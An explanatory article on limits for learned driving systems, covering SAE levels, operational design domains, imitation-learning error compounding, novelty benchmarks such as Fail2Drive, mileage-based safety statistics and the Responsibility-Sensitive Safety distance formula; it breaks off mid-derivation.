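# Setting operational limits for driving systems that learn their behaviour

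## What a driving limit is, and what changes when driving is learned

A driving automation system is the hardware and software that steers, brakes or accelerates a road vehicle for more than a moment at a time. Every such system on public roads runs within limits, which may be a number, such as a top speed, a place, such as a list of motorways, or a duty on the person in the driver's seat. Until recently engineers wrote the driving behaviour as well as the limits, so they knew in outline what the car would attempt before it reached a limit. Carmakers now sell systems that learn their behaviour from recorded driving. These systems can attempt manoeuvres that no engineer programmed, and nobody can list beforehand what they will do in a street unlike the ones in their training data.

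Driver assistance systems (often called ADAS, for advanced driver assistance systems) steer, brake or accelerate while a human driver remains responsible and must supervise. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, with no supervising driver while it is engaged. Safety depends more on the limits in a driverless car because it has no supervising driver on board who can correct unsafe behaviour that the limits fail to prevent.

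### How engineers bound conventional driver assistance

Older driver-assistance systems consist of separate functions. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead. Lane centring steers to keep the car between the painted lines. Each function has its own controller, and the engineer who writes the controller also sets limits on the speeds at which it will switch on, how hard it may brake and how sharply it may turn the wheel. UN regulations fix some of these limits. When a function reaches a limit, it sounds a warning or switches off, and the driver takes over.

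Mercedes-Benz's new Hands-Free Highway Assist follows this pattern. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* reports that the function runs only on designated divided highways, at up to 85 mph (137 km/h), while a camera tracks the driver's eyes. During the test drive, the car failed to detect a vehicle coming up fast in the left lane and began to move into its path, and the reporter grabbed the wheel to prevent a collision. The bounds do not cover this case. The function was running, so the road was presumably on the permitted list and the speed under the cap.

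That dependence on the driver is deliberate. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary for the field, defines driver assistance as unable to recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to stay attentive.

### Four kinds of limit

People use the word "limit" for four things: the conditions in which a system may run, the actions it may take, the person who must supervise it, and what happens when the system reaches a limit.

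The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system: the roads, area, weather, light and speed. SAE International gives the example of a driverless vehicle that keeps to one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The manufacturer chooses the ODD, sometimes for commercial reasons as much as technical ones. Some systems can keep driving when a required condition briefly lapses. In another SAE example, a motorway system that needs visible lane lines uses its map and the car ahead to drive through a short stretch of worn paint, and asks the person to take over only when the lines stay hidden for longer. Manufacturers of automated driving systems with a limited ODD must design them to refuse to run outside it. With driver assistance, SAE leaves the driver to judge whether switching the function on is appropriate.

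A safety envelope limits what the car does once it is running. It is the set of permitted states and actions, defined in explicit terms such as distance, speed or acceleration. For example, it can require the car to keep a minimum gap to the car in front, or to keep all four wheels on its own side of the centre line. Engineers can enforce the envelope with a runtime checker, which is separate from the planner and tests each proposed path before the car executes it. An ODD cannot replace the envelope, because a street on a dry afternoon may be well inside the ODD and the car may still drive unsafely there.

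The SAE levels specify who supervises the driving and who provides the fallback. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may have emergency braking that intervenes briefly. A Level 1 function controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 function controls both, while the driver watches the road and responds to what happens on it. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task and the person need not supervise, but must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person inside its ODD, and a Level 5 system has no ODD restrictions. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, since no set of tests can establish it. SAE also rules out fractional levels, though the industry still uses terms such as "Level 2++".

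SAE's criteria for a level don't cover which manoeuvres a system may attempt, so a level doesn't indicate the system's envelope. It also only partly determines how the driver must supervise. BMW plans to launch a Level 2 city system in Germany in 2027. According to BMWBlog's *BMW Shows How Its City Driving Assistant Works* (2026), drivers will have to keep their hands on the wheel in town, as German law requires, although BMW's motorway function lets them take their hands off. Tesla's system, also Level 2, is approved in several European countries and uses cameras to check the driver's attention, without requiring hands on the wheel even in city streets. BMW also reserves one action for the driver. After stopping for pedestrians, the car waits for the driver to press the accelerator gently, although it could technically move off unaided.

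A fallback is what the system does when a checker rejects a proposed path or when its operating conditions no longer hold. With driver assistance, the driver is the fallback. A Level 3 system prompts a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they get ready. From Level 4 upwards, the car must be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable stop to reduce the risk of a crash. The car may pull on to the hard shoulder or stop in its lane, although stopping in its lane does little to protect the traffic behind.

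### From written rules to learned planners

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the chain of separate modules that dominated automated driving for more than two decades. Perception software turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. A planner picks a path, and a controller converts it into steering, throttle and braking. Individual modules could use machine learning, but people specified the interfaces between them and wrote many of the rules for the car's behaviour.

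This arrangement suits anyone who has to set limits, because when the car does something wrong, an engineer can look for the module responsible and read the rule. But Nebot and Berrio Perez call the range of possible driving situations effectively unbounded, so developers can spend years adding rules for rare cases and still meet new ones. In the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify a further weakness in how modules share information. The planner works from a summary of the scene that may omit important details. A perception module might report a stationary lorry but leave out its hazard lights and the man carrying a parcel to a door.

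A learned planner replaces the planning rules with a model trained on data, which outputs the path the car should follow. In an end-to-end system, developers train the whole chain together, from sensor input to a path or control command. Guan and colleagues trace the idea to ALVINN, an early neural network that turned road images into steering commands, and to PilotNet, a later network that learned to steer from human demonstrations. An image alone does not determine how to steer at a junction, because the same view is compatible with turning left, turning right and driving straight on. Researchers therefore gave the model the route command as well.

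More recent designs such as UniAD keep recognisable stages for detection, prediction and planning, and train them all to improve the final plan. Guan and colleagues argue that "end-to-end" does not mean "without structure"; many current systems retain a map-like view of the scene, and some retain a safety filter. This structure helps in setting limits, because engineers can test a planned path before the vehicle follows it, and a steering angle alone gives them much less to test.

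According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, training commonly has two stages. In the first, imitation learning, the model learns to predict what human drivers did in recorded traffic. It picks up how they position themselves in a lane and merge, but it is weak wherever examples are scarce or the drivers were inconsistent. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers run the model through difficult cases, some from the fleet and some synthetic, and reward it for larger safety margins, smoother driving and fewer driver interventions.

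The reward is the nearest thing in training to a limit, but it is a poor substitute. A penalty for passing too close should make close passes rarer in the cases the model has practised, but it does not rule them out in any case. An engineer who wants a guarantee still has to impose a limit outside the model.

Researchers differ on what such a model will do in a novel situation, meaning one unlike those in its training and test data, even if only because it combines familiar elements in an unfamiliar way. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect models trained on data from large fleets to cope better there than older designs, because that data covers much more of the world. Guan and colleagues are warier because once a model strays slightly from what an expert would have done, it enters positions that its training data rarely covered, and its errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something.

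A test that replays a recorded drive and measures how close the model's path comes to the human's can miss this, because the recording continues in the same way whatever the model chooses. Exposing it requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what happens next. Nebot and Berrio Perez rely on early operational experience, which is weak evidence for a claim about situations the cars have not yet encountered.

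Carmakers are taking these systems into cities anyway, mostly with a person still responsible. InsideEVs' *BMW's Tesla FSD Rival Hits City Streets In 2027* reports that BMW's 2027 system will handle turns, lane changes and roundabouts along a navigation route, and that Rivian plans a point-to-point system for the same year. Mercedes, working with Nvidia, will open its city system to selected Californian owners in December 2026. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* reports that the company chose this approach after coming to "regret" rushing Level 3.

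A Level 3 function relieves the driver of supervision, typically on a small set of roads, while a Level 2 city system works in far more places but requires the driver to supervise throughout. An ODD that covers most of a city excludes very little of what makes driving hard, so safety depends more on the envelope and the person supervising.

### The double-parked lorry

Suppose a lorry is double-parked on a street with one lane in each direction while its driver makes a delivery. A car that comes up behind it can pass only by crossing the centre line into the oncoming lane.

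If the car's safety envelope forbids crossing the line, the ban is easy to write and fairly easy to check, but it leaves the car stuck until the lorry goes. With driver assistance this matters little, because the driver steers round the lorry. In a driverless car, the fallback is a minimal risk manoeuvre, which doesn't help because it ends with a stopped car. This car has already stopped, so it and the lorry are both blocking the lane.

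A remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance, might get it moving. In an example from SAE International, the assistant supplies a new path round unannounced roadworks, and the car drives it by itself. But if the new path crosses the centre line, someone has made an exception to the ban, and the conditions for that exception now depend on that person's judgement.

So engineers would rather write a rule that permits crossing the line in certain cases. A first attempt might let the car cross when the vehicle ahead has stood still for 20 seconds. But a queue at a red light also stands still that long, and a car that pulls out to pass it will be in the path of any vehicle turning in at the junction. The rule has to distinguish a parked lorry from one waiting in traffic. The difference is what the driver is doing, which no single measurement captures.

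Other parts of the permission are plain arithmetic. Let the car travel a distance *d* in the oncoming lane at speed *v*, and let an oncoming vehicle approach at speed *u*. The pass takes *d/v* seconds, during which the other vehicle covers *u* × *d/v*. If neither changes speed, the clear road ahead, measured from the point where the car pulls out, must be longer than

*D* = *d* × (1 + *u/v*).

With 30 metres to cover at 20 km/h and oncoming traffic at 50 km/h, *D* is 105 metres. If the oncoming driver is doing 70 km/h, it is 135 metres. A runtime checker can compute this quickly, but the result is only as accurate as its inputs. A bend, or the lorry itself, may hide the road well short of 105 metres. The speed *u* may be that of a vehicle not yet in view. The distance *d* grows if a van is standing in front of the lorry, or if the lorry pulls away halfway through the pass. The formula also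 does not account for a pedestrian who steps out from in front of the lorry.

If engineers assume the worst for each unknown, the car waits almost as long as it did under the ban. On a busy street, 105 metres of empty road may not appear for many minutes. People pass with less because they expect the oncoming driver to see them and slow down.

A learned planner has no written condition for crossing the centre line. It learns from examples of people passing parked vehicles, some carefully and some carelessly, and from the reward used in training, so it may pass well or badly. SlashGear's *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD* describes a supervised test drive in San Francisco in which the car was sometimes too hesitant and sometimes too willing to cross. The Mercedes came up behind a driverless Waymo taxi that had stopped in the road, apparently to collect a passenger. It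 stayed there until the reporter took over, although there was a clear way round and, according to the company's own presentation, the system should have coped. Elsewhere it crossed the centre line into oncoming lanes more than once, and the reporter had to take the steering.

This was one reporter's drive of about half an hour, so it can't show how often either error happens. A person in the driver's seat also couldn't tell whether a written rule had kept the car behind the taxi or the model had mistaken the taxi for ordinary waiting traffic. But preventing one error can cause the other. An absolute ban on crossing the line, properly enforced, would have stopped the incursions but also guaranteed that the car stayed stuck behind the taxi.

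Double-parked vehicles are common, and any large set of city driving data will contain thousands of them. But it may not include a double-parked lorry with a cyclist riding towards the car on the wrong side and a traffic warden waving everyone through. Every limit on a learned driving system therefore raises two questions. Which parts of the limit can engineers specify and check, as they can a speed or a clear distance? And what remains unknown about the car's behaviour in situations that the people who wrote the limit didn't anticipate and the planner's training data didn't include?

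## Tests of learned planners in rare and unfamiliar situations

A planner's benchmark score is an average over many test cases, most of them ordinary. If a planner drives perfectly except in one situation that makes up one case in 10,000, where it always crashes, the crashes lower its score by 0.01 on a scale of 100. Real results are less extreme but follow the same pattern. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026), which proposes a way to correct unsafe paths, reports that a leading planner called DiffusionDrive averages 88.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded city driving, but scores zero in 653 of the 12,146 cases. In those cases, its path hits another road user, leaves the road or goes the wrong way.

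Those cases at least resemble the planner's training data. The average is even less useful for predicting how the planner will drive in a novel situation. The way imitation learning works also gives reasons to expect the planner to drive worse there.

### How small errors compound

When a planner trained to imitate human drivers strays into positions those drivers rarely got into, its errors compound because it has few training examples of those positions.

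Ross and Bagnell put a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate as

*J*(learned) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²*ε*.

*J* is the expected total cost of a drive with *T* steps. Each step has a cost between 0, when nothing is wrong, and 1, the worst outcome. *ε* is the probability that the learned model picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. Developers can therefore estimate *ε* from recordings of the expert, without letting the model drive.

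*T* is squared because the model has *T* chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about *ε*. After that mistake it may never return to familiar positions, and it can then incur the full penalty at every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*. Multiplying these gives *T* × *ε* × *T*.

If *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, which is ten seconds of driving for a model that decides ten times a second, the added cost is at most 100² × 0.001 = 10, out of a possible total of 100. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the added cost would be at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Over 200 steps, the first bound rises to 40 and the second to 0.2.

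This is a worst-case bound, and a car may do better because many small errors on real roads are easy to correct. Ross and colleagues show that the bound grows only in proportion to *T* if the expert could recover from the model's mistakes within a few steps and the model's error stays low in the situations that its own driving produces. Their training method, DAgger, aims at the second condition. Developers let the model drive, ask the expert for the right action at each point, add the answers to the training data and train again. Letting a half-trained model make mistakes on a public road is dangerous, so developers also use safer substitutes. One, which ChauffeurNet used according to Guan and colleagues, is to add artificial disturbances to recorded drives so that the training data contains examples of recovery.

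Without an assumption about recovery, better training can't remove the worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no method avoids the quadratic growth in general, even if developers can consult the expert throughout. The theoretical results are worse for steering and braking, because these actions vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes seemingly harmless control problems in which the error of a broad class of learned models grows exponentially with the length of the run. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: having the model commit to several actions at a time and collecting more varied demonstrations.

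### Misleading correlations

A model can also predict recorded driving accurately for the wrong reason. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives the classic example, in which the training images show the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later, so the light predicts the next action in the recordings very well, and the model learns to brake when the light is on. When the model drives the car, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model may never start braking for a hazard.

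*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) named this problem "causal misidentification". More recordings of the same kind don't solve it, because the correlation holds in all of them. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a partial remedy: developers hide the car's own past positions from the model in half of the training examples, so that it has to rely on other information. Developers can block a shortcut this way only if they already suspect it.

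One way to find shortcuts is to change a single input and see whether the planned path changes when it shouldn't. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz built a planner for this purpose in *PlanT 2.0* (2025). It takes a list of objects and their positions instead of camera images, so the researchers can add, move or delete one object at a time. They found that the planner was unusually sensitive to traffic cones.

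### Closed-loop tests on changed routes

The same researchers then applied this idea to whole drives in *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026). They made 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, the simulator that most closed-loop driving research uses. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA situation that the planners were trained on, and the other contains an altered version, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or roadworks without the usual warning sign. Nothing else differs, so any consistent drop in score is due to the alteration.

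The main score, the Driving Score, is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, so a car that finishes its route but hits a pedestrian still gets 50 out of 100. The success rate is stricter, because it counts only routes that the car completes without an infraction. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned planners and one rule-based planner, and averaged three runs of each.

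| Planner | Main input | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Front camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | Front camera, with a vision-language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
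| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar (laser ranging) | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based planner | Exact object positions from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

All seven learned planners did worse on the changed routes, by 22.8% on average. PlanT 2.0 did best on the familiar routes, but its performance fell the most. It receives the exact position of every object, so perception errors can't explain its failures. The rule-based planner's score of 95.3% mainly shows that a car can complete the changed routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations, so the score isn't evidence that rules handle unforeseen events better.

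The size of the drop depended heavily on what had changed. For the four strongest learned planners, the harmonic mean of the Driving Score and the success rate fell by 7.2% when something ahead looked different but the car had to slow down or stop for it, as it would for the familiar version. The mean fell by about 34% when the car had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 53.6% when the situation called for behaviour that was rare in the training data.

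One of those behavioural tests resembles the double-parked lorry. Trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road, and the car only has to stop and wait. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7%, but in one of its crashes it had correctly detected the vehicle in front and still planned to drive on at full speed. In another test, a few pedestrians walk along the car's lane. SimLingo was almost perfect on the matching familiar routes but hit someone in 87% of cases in this test. Its text explanations of its decisions often described following a car or a cyclist that wasn't there.

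The roadworks tests exposed misleading correlations. When the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0, because it had learned to change lanes for cones and not for the obstacle itself. It also swerved round a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way. Most of the planners were better at ignoring irrelevant objects, such as a crowd standing on the pavement.

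Fail2Drive's rules forbid developers to train on its situations, because the test measures reactions to novelty only if the situations are new to the planner. Other groups already use it to test safety measures. For example, *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a rule-based guard added to a learned planner.

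Some researchers change the whole town instead of one object. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained three planners in one CARLA town and tested them in four others, where their average success rates were 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8%. The planner with the lowest success rate had the slowest collisions, at about 5 km/h on average, compared with 11 km/h for the other two. *CORAL* (2026) reported much higher success rates, at least 68% in each of seven unfamiliar towns, but those towns had no other traffic. The two papers also tested different planners, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap is due to traffic.

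Results for real street layouts conflict too. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) moved planners between simulated Boston and Singapore without retraining them. The planners failed in narrow lanes, had trouble with the change in driving side, and made series of bad choices in cluttered streets that ended in collisions involving several cars. *TerraZero* (2026), however, reports that a planner trained on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, almost matching the 0.748 of a planner whose training included Singapore. The US-trained planner learned by self-play, driving among copies of itself without human examples. It seems to follow whatever lanes the map contains, on either side of the road. Its score is therefore good evidence that it can handle changes that appear on the map, but weak evidence that it can handle those that don't, such as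 people walking in the road.

Poor sensor data is another kind of unfamiliar condition. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested five planners on ten routes with heavy noise added to their inputs. TransFuser++ had collisions on seven routes, but on only four when it could adjust itself to the noise while driving. Self-adjustment also improved the Driving Scores of all five planners. The sample of routes was small, however, and the researchers picked the best configuration for each planner where they had several. Self-adjustment also makes it harder to set limits, because the model on the road is no longer exactly the one that engineers tested.

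The scoring can also mislead. Bench2Drive, the benchmark whose scoring Fail2Drive follows, has a separate comfort score. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that this score mostly measured how long the car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. A car that waited behind a parked lorry until the end of the test would have scored very well for comfort. The paper's corrected version of the score cut the correlation to 0.06. Bench2Drive also doesn't penalise slow driving in its Driving Score, whereas an alternative CARLA protocol multiplies the score by 0.7 for each slow-driving infraction, so a cautious planner can rank high or low depending on the protocol.

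### From simulation to the road

All of these results come from simulators. Gerstenecker and colleagues regard robustness in CARLA as necessary for robustness on the road, but not sufficient. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), points out that simulation can err in both directions. A simulator that is easier than real driving hides failures and creates false confidence, while one that is harder or otherwise inaccurate produces failures that would never happen on the road, and engineers waste time fixing them.

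Both errors occurred in an experiment with a model car on indoor tracks. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran the same layouts in a simulator, in reality and in a mixed set-up where the real car's sensor data had virtual objects added. They tested an end-to-end system that steered from camera images and a modular system that detected obstacles with lidar. The table gives the number of failed runs in the three cases where simulation and reality disagreed.

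| System and test | Simulation | Reality | Mixed set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The researchers also gave the modular planner the exact positions of the obstacles, and it then completed every run in the simulator and in reality. Its earlier failures in reality had come from perception, which the simulator had made too easy. The experiment used few runs and a toy-sized car, so it can't establish how often simulator results mislead developers of full-sized cars. It does show that an end-to-end system can pass every simulated test in an unfamiliar place and then fail every real one.

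Comparable experiments on public roads are rare. *DriveE2E* (2025) explains that no two passes through a real junction involve the same traffic, so researchers can't give two planners the same test, and staging the traffic could endanger other road users. Researchers would also have to adapt their models to a real car's sensors and controls.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

If engineers can't test every situation, a car might detect when it is in an unfamiliar one, then slow down or hand over to a person. Some detectors check for one known problem, as Tesla's does for poor visibility, but a general novelty detector has to work for problems that no one specified in advance.

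*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a detector that monitors the system's own forecasts. The car predicts where other road users will go, then measures how wrong it was a moment later. In familiar traffic, these errors follow a known statistical pattern that allows for easier and harder stretches. The detector raises an alarm when the pattern changes.

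Any such detector can miss a novel situation or notice it too late, and it can also raise an alarm when nothing is unusual. Engineers trade these errors against each other when they set the alarm threshold. A higher threshold requires more evidence, so it reduces false alarms but delays real ones. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 14 metres in each second of delay.

False alarms are a serious problem because novelty is rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 90% of novel scenes and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. In 10,000 scenes, it will raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. A supervising driver would soon stop paying attention to the alarms. A driverless car would needlessly slow down or stop in front of traffic about 100 times.

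A detector may also miss what the planner misses. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that uses a planner's internal data to predict collisions. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 10%, the monitor was less able to predict collisions with objects that the planner had missed, though it still predicted some. A detector for strange objects may also not respond to familiar ones in a strange arrangement. In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ drove into the vehicle blocking the road despite recognising it, so an alarm for unrecognised objects would probably not have gone off.

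### What proof and mileage can establish

In principle, engineers could avoid sampling by using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has some property, such as safety, for every input in a defined set. This is feasible for a simple cruise controller, because the inputs are a few numbers and the property can be written as a formula: the controller brakes for every speed up to 130 km/h and every gap below a certain length.

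The corresponding property for an end-to-end system would be that it brakes for every image with a pedestrian in the car's path. To prove it, engineers would need an exact definition, in terms of pixels, of the images that contain a pedestrian, and no one can write one. A pedestrian may be a child in a costume, or someone visible only as a pair of legs below an open van door. If engineers use a second neural network to decide which images count, the proof depends on that network being right.

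Engineers may be able to prove that slightly changing every pixel in a particular image will not change the planner's output. This covers some sensor noise around images they already have, but not a pedestrian who appears in none of them. They can also prove that a runtime checker will reject any path that passes too close to an object on its list, provided the list is correct.

The other approach is to drive many miles and count crashes. If fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the probability of none in *N* miles is *e*^(−*rN*). The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%. That happens when *rN* is about 3, so the bound after *N* miles with no fatal crash is about 3/*N*.

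The recent US road death rate is around 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show that a system's rate of fatal crashes is below that figure, a company needs to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 11 years to cover that distance. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to nearly 400 million miles.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) revisits a study by the research organisation RAND, which estimated that showing a system is 20% better than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles of driving, with some 43 deaths expected. A more conservative Bayesian method, which avoids hidden optimistic assumptions about the system's safety before testing, requires 10 to 20 times as many miles.

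These calculations assume that the system stays the same. The safety engineer Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a specialist mailing list, objects that any software update or change in the environment may invalidate the earlier miles. On the strictest view, *N* goes back to zero with each release, and a company that updates its cars monthly would have to drive 250 million miles a month.

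Discarding a system's safety record after every update is too strict if an update changes only the screen layout. With a modular system, engineers can sometimes argue that the planning code is unchanged and that its record still counts. Retraining an end-to-end model can alter its behaviour in any situation, including those the new training data was not meant to affect. The company then needs separate evidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Repeating earlier tests supplies some of this evidence, but only for the situations they already cover.

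### Situations that nobody has listed

Developers can estimate how often their cars will meet something new, even though they can't say what it will be. Simple frequencies don't work for this because dividing the number of sightings by the total gives anything not yet seen a probability of zero. In an example from Sampson's *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation*, someone logs a thousand birds in a garden without seeing a nightingale, although nightingales do sometimes visit.

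While working on the Enigma code in the Second World War, I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a better way to estimate the probability that the next event is of an unseen type, according to the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). It is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 50 types appear only once. The chance that the next event is of a new type is then about 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The reasoning is that if you remove each event from the log in turn, its type will be missing from the other 9,999 events in 50 of the 10,000 cases.

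If the fleet logs 1,000 such events a day, about five of them should be of a new type. This estimate holds only while future driving resembles past driving, so it no longer applies when the company moves to another city. It also depends on how analysts define a type. "Parked vehicle blocks lane" might be one type, or several thousand if analysts separate every combination of weather, road width and bystander. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, note that it is always possible to find another type of scenario. The estimate also doesn't distinguish dangerous events from harmless ones.

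Developers commonly drive a car until something goes wrong, fix the problem and drive on. How well this works depends on how quickly they stop meeting new types of hazard. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (Safe Autonomy, 2018) argues that this may not happen fast enough. Two cars might each meet a hazard they can't handle once in 100,000 miles. The first has ten such hazards, each met once in a million miles, so it is safe after ten fixes. The second has 100,000, each met once in ten billion miles. Ten fixes reduce its risk by only 0.01%, and the next failure will almost certainly come from a hazard nobody has seen before.

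The two cars would have the same crash record at first, but the Good–Turing estimate could distinguish them, because the share of new types soon falls to zero for the first car and hardly changes for the second. Koopman does not claim to know that real driving is like the second car's case. He argues that, if it is, fixing failures one by one will not make a car safe, and the car also needs some way to cope with surprises. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he gives much of that job to remote assistants and says that the industry has to take their effectiveness more seriously.

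ISO 21448, the main international standard on this problem, covers hazards that arise even though every component works as designed, for example when a planner has never learned that a hay bale is an obstacle. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard divides scenarios into four classes by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. If engineers know that a planner has trouble with double-parked lorries, that scenario is known and hazardous, and they can work on it. The unknown hazardous class, often called "unknown unsafe", is the one that concerns novel situations. Manufacturers have to search for these scenarios and reduce the risk from those they find, until they can argue that the risk from those still undiscovered is acceptably low.

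The number of unknown scenarios a manufacturer discovers is a poor measure of the risk that remains. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the size of a scenario class in ISO 21448 is the number of scenarios in it, regardless of their risk. A manufacturer could find a thousand unknown scenarios and miss the one that causes most of the deaths. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but doesn't give the number or probability of hazardous scenarios.

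Koopman's *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if hazards have a heavy tail, it may cost too much to find enough of the unknown ones for high confidence before release, even when all the evidence from known hazards is favourable. ISO 21448 partly allows for this. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a process in which manufacturers keep looking for new hazards after the cars are on sale and use what they find to revise the design. Some road users will therefore meet a hazardous scenario before the engineers know about it.

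## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a formula for safe distance

Engineers can't list every hazard a car will meet, but some rules hold whatever the hazard is. If a car has enough room to stop behind the vehicle in front, it can avoid hitting that vehicle whatever made it brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) built a safety envelope on this idea in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* and called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers.

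Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is based on the premise that absolute safety is impossible. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with vehicles on all sides, can do nothing to stop one of them from hitting it, and the only way to avoid that position is to stay parked. Its goal is therefore a car that never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. The model for this is the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm someone else.

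Responsibility-Sensitive Safety turns that duty into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, which is "given, not taken". It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

To make the rules precise, RSS defines a minimum distance lengthways and another sideways. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only when both distances are too short. Cars side by side in separate lanes are very close lengthways, but the situation becomes dangerous only if one drifts towards the other. Once it does, RSS requires a "proper response" from each car. A car following another must brake, and cars side by side must stop moving towards each other.

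### Deriving the following distance

The minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction depends on six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *vr* | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| *vf* | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time before the rear car starts to brake | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
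| *bmin* | Weakest braking by the rear car after the response time | 4 m/s² |
| *bmax* | Hardest braking that the rear car allows for in the front car | 8 m/s² |

Suppose the front car brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates for its whole response time. It covers *vr*·*ρ* + ½·*a*·*ρ*², which is 15.4 metres in the example, and reaches a speed of *vr* + *ρ*·*a*, or 31.5 m/s.

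It then brakes. A car that brakes steadily at a rate *b* from a speed *v* stops in *v*²/(2*b*), so the rear car needs another (*vr* + *ρ*·*a*)²/(2·*bmin*), or 124 metres. Meanwhile the front car stops in *vf*²/(2·*bmax*), or 56.3 metres. The rear car must not use up more than the original gap plus the distance that the front car travels, so the minimum gap is

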